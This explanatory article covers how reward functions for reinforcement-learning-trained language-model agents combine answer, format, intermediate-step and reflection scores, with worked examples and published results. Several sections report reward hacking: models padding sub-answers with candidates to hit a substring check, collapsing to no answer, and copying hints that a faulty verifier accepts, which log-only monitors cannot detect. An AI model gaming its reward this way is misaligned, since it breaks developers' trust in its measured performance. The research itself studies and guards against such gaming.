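# Multi-term rewards for language-model agents: scoring answers, format and reflection, and how the scores are gamed

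## How an agent is trained on a reward made of several terms

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine and reading the results before it answers. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and for agents it is frequently a sum of separate scores, called reward terms. One term rewards a correct final answer, and others may reward useful intermediate steps, output in the required format, or checking and correcting earlier work. Most published evidence on multi-term rewards comes from open models of roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters, trained in 2025 and 2026.

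### One rollout, four scores

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show a full attempt by a search agent they trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The question asked for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born. The agent wrote a line of reasoning about what it had to find, then searched for the fragrance and got a Wikipedia passage that named Britney Spears. It searched for her birthplace and got a passage that gave it as McComb, Mississippi. It already had enough to answer, but it ran a third search on the location of McComb, which Jin and colleagues interpret as self-verification. It then answered "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference answer. A complete attempt like this one, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer, is called a rollout.

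Four terms can score it. The final-answer term is 1, because the answer is correct. The intermediate term covers sub-answers, retrieved documents and tool calls made on the way; here the agent needed two facts (the singer and the birthplace) and found both, so this term is also 1. The format term is 1 if the reasoning, the searches and the answer each sit inside the required tags. The reflection term rewards text in which the agent checks or criticises its own earlier output, and the third search earns it. The general reward multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

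$$R = w_{\text{ans}}\,r_{\text{ans}} + w_{\text{int}}\,r_{\text{int}} + w_{\text{fmt}}\,r_{\text{fmt}} + w_{\text{ref}}\,r_{\text{ref}}$$

With weights of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the rollout's total reward is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.5. The weights are illustrative, but their sizes are ordinary. Three of the four scores are also illustrative, since Jin and colleagues rewarded only the final answer. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct format. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *RE-Searcher*, gave a weight of 0.1 to each of a search agent's judgements about its own search results, and used a second language model to decide whether the judgement was right.

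Jin and colleagues also give an example of a failure, in which a model they trained without a search engine mistook the singer for Beyoncé and answered "Houston". It put its reasoning and answer in the correct tags, so under the same weights the output receives a reward of 0.1, all for format. The table adds two invented rollouts to make a group of four.

| Rollout | Final answer (×1) | Intermediate (×0.3) | Format (×0.1) | Reflection (×0.1) | Total |
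|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "McComb, Mississippi", after two searches and a check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "New Orleans", after the same two searches, no check (invented) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "Houston", no search, tags correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "Houston", no search, tags missing (invented) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the two Houston answers scores higher than the other, although both are equally wrong. The auxiliary terms (every term except final-answer correctness) add up to at most 0.5, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one. They can still make one wrong answer score higher than another. In *A-RSI* (2026), a self-improvement method for models that handle images as well as text, the auxiliary terms also cannot lift a wrong answer above a right one, as long as the answer checker works, but formatting a wrong answer still raises its reward.

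### Turning scores into updates

A developer can also train a model by supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write both methods as one expression. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, the update is

$$\text{coefficient} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

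where π is the model's probability for that token and θ stands for its parameters. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely in that context and a negative one makes it less likely. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for every token of the example. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward that the text earned.

Training an agent is more complicated than training a model on single responses, because other software writes part of the rollout. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally contrasts agent training with the older setting, in which the model sees a prompt, writes one response and receives one score. An agent acts over many steps, sees only part of its environment at a time, and can change what it sees next with each action. The paper's reward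 function for agents gives one reward when the task is complete, may give smaller rewards for progress at individual steps, and is zero otherwise.

In *Search-R1*, the model writes until it closes either a search request or an answer. After a search request, the system sends the query to the search engine, adds the top three passages to the text, and lets the model continue. If the model has produced neither a search request nor an answer, the system inserts a stock sentence telling it to rethink. The rollout ends when the model answers or has taken four actions. Jin and colleagues then leave the retrieved passages out of the update, because otherwise the algorithm would also adjust the model's probabilities for text that came from Wikipedia.

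What remains is to choose the coefficient. The raw reward is a poor choice: a total of 0.4 may be excellent on a hard question and bad on an easy one. The useful quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than some baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that is still common, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, which learns to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares the model's attempts with one another:

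1. The model produces a group of G rollouts for the same question.
2. The reward function scores each rollout, giving r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage as its coefficient, and the algorithm updates the model.

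In symbols, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Clipping and a penalty keep the updates small. Clipping limits the gain from moving a token's probability far from its old value, and the penalty discourages the model from drifting from a fixed reference copy.

If the four rollouts in the table form one group and the reward is the final-answer term alone, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √0.1875, or about 0.433. The McComb rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely, including the redundant third search, and everything it wrote in the other three less likely.

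The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that such an advantage is entirely relative to the other attempts at the same prompt. It also points out that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias. When almost all attempts at a question fail, or almost all succeed, the standard deviation is small and the advantages become large. If two of four attempts are correct, each correct one gets +1, while a single correct attempt gets +1.73 out of four and +3.87 out of sixteen. Multiplying a reward with only one term by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. With several terms, the relative weights do matter, and normalising the sum can change how much each term counts.

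### Where the pattern came from

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) set the pattern for such rewards. It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by reinforcement learning. The reward for the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had two equally weighted terms. An accuracy reward checked the answer by rule, either comparing a mathematical result with the reference or running a program against test cases. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared the rewards of 16 attempts at each question. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes computing power. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next version DeepSeek added a third term,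 the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

When researchers then began building agents, Jin and colleagues dropped the format term because their model already followed the required structure. They rewarded only an exact match, so an answer earned full credit if it matched the reference and none otherwise. They also avoided scoring intermediate steps, and they argue that this simple reward is enough for an agent to learn to search.

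Other methods added terms to the reward. In June 2025 *SRPO* (2025), a method for models that reason about images, kept the accuracy and format terms at 0.5 each and added a reflection term. In January 2026 *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) described an outcome score plus a weighted format score as the predominant reward for search agents, and a newer form that adds a score for each step. The step scores vary widely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists rewards for retrying a search, for the quality of the evidence and for reaching the answer in few steps.

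Some recent rewards combine all four kinds of term. *MemRetriever* (2026) trains an agent to search a long-term memory. It rewards the agent for its searches and for reflection that removes redundant evidence while keeping the evidence that matters, and it penalizes format errors. When the agent stops, a separate model writes an answer from the collected evidence, and the quality of that answer determines the final reward.

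Some designs go beyond a plain sum by using a gate, a rule that counts one term only if another condition holds. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), which trains a model to inspect images with tools, adds four sub-rewards, but its self-correction reward is 1 only if the final answer is right and the reasoning contains a fixed word that marks a re-examination. Sarangi and Salam gate correctness on format, checking the answer only after the output has passed the format test.

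### Why designers add terms

The first reason is that a correctness score is sparse. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so when all the rollouts fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This is common at the cold start, when the agent almost never succeeds. If an agent solves a question 2 percent of the time, the chance that all G independent rollouts in a group fail is 0.98 to the power G. With 5 rollouts per question, as in *Search-R1*'s GRPO runs, 90 percent of groups would carry no signal. With 16, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the figure is 72 percent, and even with 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it is 27 percent. The advantages are also zero when every rollout succeeds. *ARBOR* (2026) addresses these uniform groups by scoring the search process, since that score can still differ between rollouts with identical outcomes.

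The second reason is that a correctness score doesn't reflect how the agent reached its answer. In the worked example, the New Orleans rollout found both facts it needed and failed only at the end, yet it got the same −0.58 as a bare guess, and GRPO applied that penalty even to its two good search queries. *S³-R1* (2026) makes this case for agents that must combine several documents, where three perfect searches followed by a failed final step get no reward. It instead averages the exact-match score with the fraction of the needed documents that the agent retrieved. Scoring only correctness also gives full marks to a lucky guess.

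In an example from Wen and colleagues, one missing word in a query made a rollout fail. The agent had to confirm the birth date of the actor Kevin McCarthy. A query with his name and "birth date" returned a politician of the same name, while a query that included the word "actor" found the right man. Training on a final-answer score lowers the probability of the whole failed rollout without identifying the missing word as the cause.

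Both reasons show that a correctness score leaves information out, but not that a given extra term supplies the missing information. *ARBOR* argues that popular step scores, such as information gain or retrieval cost, are easy to count but miss the quality of a search strategy. An agent can therefore score well on these measures without searching well.

The result is reward hacking, in which the agent raises the measured reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. This can happen because the reward only approximates the designer's aim, and training optimises the approximation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that each additional term gives the model one more thing to exploit. Reward hacking is possible with the weights from the fragrance example. Suppose one agent answers 40 percent of questions correctly from memory, never searches, never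 checks itself and ignores the tags. Its average reward is 0.4. A second agent retrieves every needed document, keeps all its tags in order and writes a check that earns the reflection term, but always gives a wrong answer. Its average reward is 0.5. Training that moved the model from the first behaviour to the second would raise the average reward while accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero, even though no single wrong answer outscores a right one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure, which the terms cause in combination even when each is reasonable by itself.

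## Scoring the final answer

The final-answer term needs a rule that turns an answer into a number. Training code compares a short factual answer with a reference answer, runs tests on a program, and compares a tool call with a reference call part by part. Each rule can reject good answers or accept bad ones, and the model learns from these wrong scores too.

### Exact match and F1

Exact match, the only reward term Jin and colleagues used, checks whether the text inside the agent's answer tags is the same string as the reference. Implementations usually lowercase both strings and strip punctuation first, so "mccomb mississippi" would still match "McComb, Mississippi". Any other difference in wording reduces the score to 0. In the fragrance example, an agent that answers "McComb" has found the right town but gets 0, the same as an agent that answers "Houston".

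F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For "McComb", precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The table shows scores for this near miss and some other possible answers.

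| Answer (reference: "McComb, Mississippi") | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "McComb" | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| "Jackson, Mississippi" (wrong city) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| "Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi" | 0 | 2/7 | 1 | 0.44 |
| "Houston" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 gives partial credit to a near miss, but it can also score a wrong city above a correct answer written as a full sentence. Suppose the correct answer is "McComb, Mississippi" and four rollouts answer "McComb", "Jackson, Mississippi", "Houston" and "New Orleans". Under exact match, all four score 0, so GRPO provides no training signal. Under F1, their advantages are +1.26, +0.70, −0.98 and −0.98, so training makes "McComb" more likely, but also the wrong answer "Jackson, Mississippi".

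Several search agents make this tradeoff. *ReSearch* (2025) scores answers by F1 and adds a format check, and *SAAS* (2026) uses F1 because it gives a smoother signal than a right-or-wrong score.

A smoother signal also makes the training curve harder to read. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares training logs for different rewards, with one run of each. Reward peaked 45 percent higher in the F1 run than in the exact-match run (0.314 versus 0.216), but the share of exactly correct answers during training peaked at almost the same level (21.9 percent versus 21.6 percent). The paper therefore ranks its rewards by exact match on held-out questions.

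F1 and exact match can diverge. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's F1 reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Some of the drop could come from correct answers in looser wording, which can still score well on F1 but fail exact match. The paper, however, treats the drop as a real loss of accuracy.

F1 also gives a missing answer zero, the same score as an answer that shares no words with the reference. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), which studies the design of *Search-R1*, training on F1 collapsed because the agent increasingly gave no answer. The paper's explanation is that giving no answer scores no lower than giving a wrong one and avoids the work of reasoning. Its modified reward, F1+, stopped the collapse by subtracting 0.1 if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers.

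### Programs and tool calls

Code rewards usually come from running the program against unit tests, which are fixed inputs with known outputs. Unlike exact match, this accepts a correct program however it is written. But an incorrect program can also pass if the tests leave out the inputs it gets wrong. For example, if a leap-year function is tested only on 2023 and 2024, one that just checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, even though it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year.

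A tool call can be checked for the tool's name, the names of its parameters and their values. The strict approach gives a reward only if all of these match. One of the baselines in *SpaceTools* (2025), a project on spatial reasoning, uses such a reward. The model gets 1.0 if the format, the tool name and all the arguments match a reference call, and the tools never run during training. *MATCH* (2026) describes a similar all-or-nothing reward in an earlier system, Tool-N1, and contrasts it with the additive score in *ToolRL*.

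In *ToolRL* (2025), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues trained models on 4,000 examples, splitting longer tasks into single steps. At each step, the model sees the dialogue so far and must produce the next tool call or calls. The reward scores these calls, instead of a final answer, by comparing them with a reference. Let G be the set of reference calls and P the set of the model's calls, and let N_G and N_P be the sets of tool names in each. For reference call j, let K_j be its set of parameter names and K′_j the set in the model's matching call. The correctness reward, which He, Bi and colleagues reused in *SAW* (2026), is the sum of three scores.

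**Tool names.** The number of names in both sets, divided by the number in either:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

**Parameter names.** The same ratio for the parameter names of each reference call, added over the calls:

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|K_j \cap K'_j|}{|K_j \cup K'_j|}$$

**Parameter values.** One point for each reference parameter whose value the model reproduced exactly. With v_j(k) as the reference value of parameter k and v′_j(k) as the model's value, the score counts the matches:

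$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \#\{\,k \in K_j : v'_j(k) = v_j(k)\,\}$$

If there are several calls, the program pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in the way that gives the highest total, R_max. The best possible total, S_max, is one point for the tool names, one for each reference call and one for each reference parameter. The last step scales the result to the range −3 to 3:

$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{j} |K_j|, \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

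Suppose the reference call asks a weather tool for the forecast in McComb on 5 December in Celsius. The model calls the right tool with the right city, but gives 6 December and leaves out the unit.

1. The tool name matches, so r_name is 1.
2. The model used two of the three parameter names and added none, so r_param is 2/3.
3. Only the city has the right value, so r_value is 1.
4. The total is 2.67. With one call and three parameters, S_max is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.
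5. The reward is 6 × 2.67 / 5 − 3 = 0.2.

A perfect call would get 3 and a call with nothing right would get −3. An all-or-nothing reward would give the weather call its lowest score.

Under this formula, parameter values make up most of the score when a call has many parameters. With ten parameters, the values are worth 10 of the 12 available points. An extra call to a tool that is already in use doesn't lower the score, because N_P is a set and the other two sums run only over the reference calls.

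Exact comparison of values can also reject correct answers that are written differently from the reference. *From Large to Super-Tiny* (2025), a study of small models that turn user requests into function calls, notes that "11:00 pm" and "23:00" mean the same thing, and that a request to turn the volume up slightly has several valid calls. Its evaluations used a language model as a judge, which agreed with human experts on 93 percent of 3,000 test samples.

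To test whether partial credit helps, Qian and colleagues trained the same models with stricter versions of the reward. The strictest version gave credit only if the whole set of calls matched the reference. The table shows overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

| Model | Full partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 46.2% | 36.7% |
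| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1% | 36.0% |

All three models scored higher with partial credit than without it. The paper gives one score for each combination, so the small gap for Qwen2.5-3B could be noise. For the 1.5B model, the largest difference was in recognising that no available tool fits the request, where accuracy was 56.4 percent with partial credit and 12.2 percent without it.

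A higher correctness reward did not always mean a better model. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 400 worked examples before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning but scored 46.4 percent on the leaderboard, compared with 53.0 percent without the fine-tuning.

### What a correct answer hides

Even a perfectly accurate correctness score depends only on the answer. The *Search-R1* prompt lets the agent answer directly if it finds it needs no further knowledge. An agent that remembers where Britney Spears was born therefore earns the same score of 1 as an agent that looks it up, and training reinforces recall and search equally. The difference between recall and search matters when a question concerns something that has changed or that the model never learned.

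Designers who care whether an agent used a tool to reach its answer have to score that separately, and they disagree about which behaviour to encourage. F1+ subtracts 0.1 from the reward when an agent answers without searching, even if the answer is right. *SAAS* penalises correct rollouts for searches that the question did not require. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools, measures how often the model succeeds on each question with and without tools before reinforcement learning. Its reward then favours tool use only on questions where tools helped.

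The reward for a correct answer also goes to any bad searches the agent made along the way. *CriticSearch* (2025) attributes the collapse of long training runs on a 3-billion-parameter model to this noise.

The reasoning may have nothing to do with the answer. *From Large to Super-Tiny* used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. During training, the model tended to guess which function to call, regardless of the reasoning it had just written. In the paper's example, the user mentions New York. The model reasons that the user may want to hear the Taylor Swift song "Welcome to New York", then calls an encyclopedia function with "New York" as the subject. If the user did want the encyclopedia, scoring only the answer would give this response full marks.

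The researchers changed the answer reward so that the reasoning must name the chosen function at least once, and the last function it names must be the one in the answer. Breaking either rule counts as an unreadable answer and gets the lowest score:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2 |
| Wrong, but the function and at least one parameter's name and value are right | −1.2 |
| Wrong, but the function and at least one parameter's name are right | −1.25 |
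| Wrong in any other way | −1.5 |
| Missing, unreadable, not a listed function, or the reasoning does not end on the function in the answer | −2 |

In this scheme, a partly right call scores at most 0.3 above other wrong answers and stays 3.2 below a correct one, so the model gains little from near misses. *From Large to Super-Tiny* reports that the new rule solved the problem of unconnected reasoning. But the rule checks only that the function's name appears in the right place, so a model could still guess the function first and write its name at the end of irrelevant reasoning.

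### When the checker accepts wrong answers

In the examples so far, every answer marked fully correct was correct, except the leap-year function, which passed its tests despite being wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied what happens when a verifier, the program that checks answers, accepts some wrong ones. They call these accepted wrong answers "hacks".

They built a task that let them measure true correctness separately from the verifier's score. Each prompt contains six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, then 122112 becomes 12 21 21 12 12 21. A response is correct only if all 12 digits of its final answer are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain at least one error,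 so a response that copies the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions (30 percent), copied hints (30 percent) and answers that the verifier rejects (40 percent). They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt, and repeated this with five random seeds. They tested each final model on 32 new prompts with four responses each.

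| Share of test responses | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Truly correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |

Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs. The same happened with a second starting mixture of 40 percent correct solutions, 40 percent copied hints and 20 percent rejected answers. Acceptance rose from 80.5 to 98.8 percent, and correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 percent.

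GRPO cannot prevent this, because it treats a correct solution and a copied hint alike. In a group of eight with three correct answers, three copied hints and two rejected answers, each accepted response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. The update favours accepted responses in general, and the reward does not determine whether correct solutions or copied hints increase faster.

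Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. True correctness is then p(1 − q), assuming, as the paper does, that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up more of the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. Hacks also contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so an early lead can make them still more common.

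In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of accepted responses that were hacks. When it was 10 percent, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. In the language-model experiment, hacks initially made up 56 percent of accepted responses. That experiment was also designed to make hacking easy, with a hint in every prompt and copied hints in the fine-tuning data. It therefore shows that a faulty checker can reverse the effect of training, but not how often this happens in practice.

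Moya and colleagues prove that the training logs, which record prompts, responses and verifier scores, look the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so no monitor that uses only these logs can detect the problem. They raised final correctness to 95.2 percent by checking a random quarter of the accepted responses for true correctness, about 72 checks per run, and using the results to steer the updates away from hacks.

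The correctness term is therefore also a proxy, and any scheme that relies on it inherits its errors. Some designs try to keep the other terms from being gamed by awarding them only when the answer is scored as correct. If such a design had used this verifier, about 98 percent of the responses it accepted after GRPO training would have been wrong.

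## Crediting intermediate answers and steps

A program can score an intermediate step only if it has something to compare the step with, but most datasets contain just a question and its answer. Designers mainly score three things, which differ in the reference data they need.

| What earns credit | How a program checks it | What the training data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| A correct sub-answer, such as the singer's name on the way to her birthplace | It compares each sub-answer with its own reference | A reference for every intermediate step |
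| A retrieved document that contains the answer | It looks for the reference answer in the retrieved text | A question and its answer; stricter versions also need a list of supporting passages |
| Complete tool use | A second language model judges whether the agent made every call that the request needed | Only the request |

The checks that need less data are less reliable. A document can contain the right words by accident, and a judge model can be wrong.

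### Correct sub-answers

In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Qiu and colleagues at Apple and Duke University had models alternate between reasoning and giving sub-answers that the user can see, instead of reasoning to the end and then answering. A program can then compare each sub-answer with a reference. The researchers used two datasets that have references for the intermediate steps. Knights and Knaves consists of logic puzzles about who lies and who tells the truth, and MuSiQue consists of questions that combine facts from several documents. The models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, used no tools.

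The total reward is the sum of a format term, a final-answer term and an intermediate term. With λ_f and λ_a as weights, the first two are

$$r_{\text{format}} = \lambda_f \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{format correct} \\ -1 & \text{format incorrect} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{final}} = \lambda_a \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{answer correct} \\ -1.5 & \text{answer wrong} \\ -2 & \text{answer unreadable} \end{cases}$$

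The program scores the final answer only if the format is correct. The intermediate term then adds up to 0.5, provided that three conditions hold:

1. The final answer is correct.
2. The format is valid.
3. Accuracy in the current training batch is higher than accuracy in the previous batch minus 0.05.

Xie and colleagues say the third condition requires the model to be improving, but the formula blocks the credit only when accuracy drops by five percentage points or more.

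They tried three ways to calculate the credit. Let m be the number of reference sub-answers, c the number the model got right, and k_j the step at which it first got sub-answer j right.

- **All or none:** 0.5 if every sub-answer is correct, and otherwise 0.
- **Partial credit:** 0.5 × c/m.
- **Time-discounted:** 0.5 if every sub-answer is correct. Otherwise the credit is 0.5 × (1/m) × Σ 1/k_j, summed over the correct sub-answers, so early ones count for more.

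Suppose the question asks for the capital of the state where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. The reference sub-answers are Britney Spears, McComb and Mississippi, and the final answer is Jackson. The rollouts in the table are invented.

| Sub-answers | Final answer | All or none | Partial credit | Time-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britney Spears, McComb, Mississippi | Jackson | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
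| Britney Spears, Kentwood, Mississippi | Jackson | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Britney Spears, McComb, Louisiana | Baton Rouge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under time discounting, one wrong sub-answer removes more than half of the credit, and a mistake at the first step would cut it to 0.14. The last rollout gets no credit under any variant because its final answer is wrong, although two of its three sub-answers are correct. The intermediate term therefore does not help at the cold start, since it only uses sub-answers to rank rollouts whose final answers are correct.

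To test whether the conditions matter, Xie and colleagues also trained a model that received intermediate credit without having to meet them. The table shows accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. The average also covers three tests that the training data did not include: GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (academic subjects) and MATH (mathematics problems).

| Intermediate credit | Knights and Knaves | MuSiQue | Average of five tests |
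|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 70.0% | 41.6% |
| Without conditions | 31.3% | 64.0% | 39.2% |
| With conditions, partial credit | 49.8% | 69.0% | 47.8% |
| With conditions, all or none | 51.3% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| With conditions, time-discounted | 53.3% | 71.0% | 50.1% |

Unconditional credit did worse than no credit. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model may pursue correct sub-answers at the expense of the final one, and that a mixed reward makes it harder to trace success to particular actions. The drop is only 2.4 points on about 1,100 test questions, with one score per method, so it could be chance. The gap of roughly 9 to 11 points between conditional and unconditional credit is much harder to attribute to chance. But the experiment switched all three conditions on or off together, so it cannot show which made the difference.

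Time-discounted credit added about 18 points on Knights and Knaves and on GPQA, but only one point on MuSiQue, the test that most resembles a search agent's work. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 70.4 to 74.3 percent.

The timing of the sub-answers also mattered. When the model gave them during its reasoning, the conditional credit raised average accuracy on four tests from 34.6 to 44.9 percent. In a variant where the model listed them after finishing its reasoning, just before the final answer, the credit raised accuracy only from 31.7 to 33.1 percent. This suggests that sub-answers help mainly when later reasoning can build on them.

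An early version of the check accepted a sub-answer if the reference answer appeared anywhere inside it. The models soon learned to write long sub-answers that listed many candidates, such as 41, 42 and 43, so that one of them would match. Xie and colleagues then required an exact match.

### Documents that contain the answer

Rewards for retrieval often use the same kind of substring match. The agent does not write the documents, so it cannot list candidate answers in them, but it can choose queries that retrieve documents containing the right words.

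Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to *Search-R1*, tested such a reward on Qwen2.5 base models. They started from a reward for the final answer and the format, and added a bonus of 0.1 if the final answer was wrong, the format was right and the retrieved text contained the reference answer. With the format weight of 0.2 that they used for 3-billion-parameter models, the rewards are:

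| Final answer | Format | Answer in retrieved text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Either | 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | Either | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Correct | Yes | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Correct | No | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Either | 0 |

The bonus goes only to wrong answers, which reverses the first condition in the interleaved-reasoning reward. It is meant to provide a signal when the agent searches well but still fails. The next table shows average exact match on seven question-answering datasets.

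| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval bonus | With retrieval bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The 3B model under PPO lost almost five points on average and did worse on all seven datasets. The other three averages changed by 1.5 points or less. In further runs with the 7B model under PPO, larger bonuses lowered accuracy more.

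Jin and colleagues offer two explanations. The final-answer term may already teach the agent to write good queries, because finding the right document usually leads to a correct answer. The substring match may also restrict the agent's searches, steering it away from what it would have learned from the final answer alone. Neither explains why the 3B model's performance fell under PPO but not under GRPO. Each combination has only one score, so one poor training run could account for the difference.

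Other evidence indicates that the final-answer term does not teach good searching by itself. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B agent only on exact match. The agent skipped the search, repeated a query or made an invalid search in 23.4 percent of its rollouts, and those rollouts retrieved the answer less often than the others (43.2 versus 64.5 percent). The format term in Jin and colleagues' baseline may already have removed some of the invalid searches, but it does not discourage repeated queries.

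Wang and colleagues used almost the same check as Jin and colleagues, but in a separate stage of training instead of adding it to the final-answer score. They first trained the agent only to retrieve text that contained the answer, then only on the final answer. The share of rollouts with faulty searches fell to 7.0 percent, and the share that retrieved the answer rose from 59.5 to 64.5 percent. The two-stage method also gave more accurate answers than a reward that combined both scores from the start. A retrieval check can therefore help as a separate first stage even when adding it to the final-answer score is useless or harmful.

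Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, separated two choices that these experiments mix: what to credit and which part of the rollout to give the credit to. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 14,000 questions, with five rollouts per question and F1 as the final-answer term. They built the questions from linked facts, each tied to a Wikipedia passage, so they knew which passages every sub-question needed.

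One of their examples asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. The agent has to identify the monarch, find his father and then find the father's dynasty. In one search, it retrieved passages for the first and third facts but nothing that linked the king to his father. Huang and colleagues compared three scores for such a search:

- **Evidence coverage** is the share of sub-questions whose passages the agent has found, here 2/3.
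- **Coverage with prerequisites** counts a fact only once the agent has also found the facts it depends on. The missing father blocks the dynasty, so the score is 1/3.
- **Answer match** is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer, as in Jin and colleagues' check.

All three credit only progress beyond the previous best, so the agent gains nothing by retrieving the same passage again.

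They then assigned the credit in two ways. One adds 0.25 times the score to the reward of the whole rollout, which changes the advantage of every token the model wrote. The other leaves that advantage alone and adds extra credit only to the words of the search query. This extra credit depends on how much new evidence the search found compared with other rollouts' searches at the same step, and it can be negative if the search found less than average.

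| Average F1 on seven datasets | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the search query |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.8 | 53.0 |

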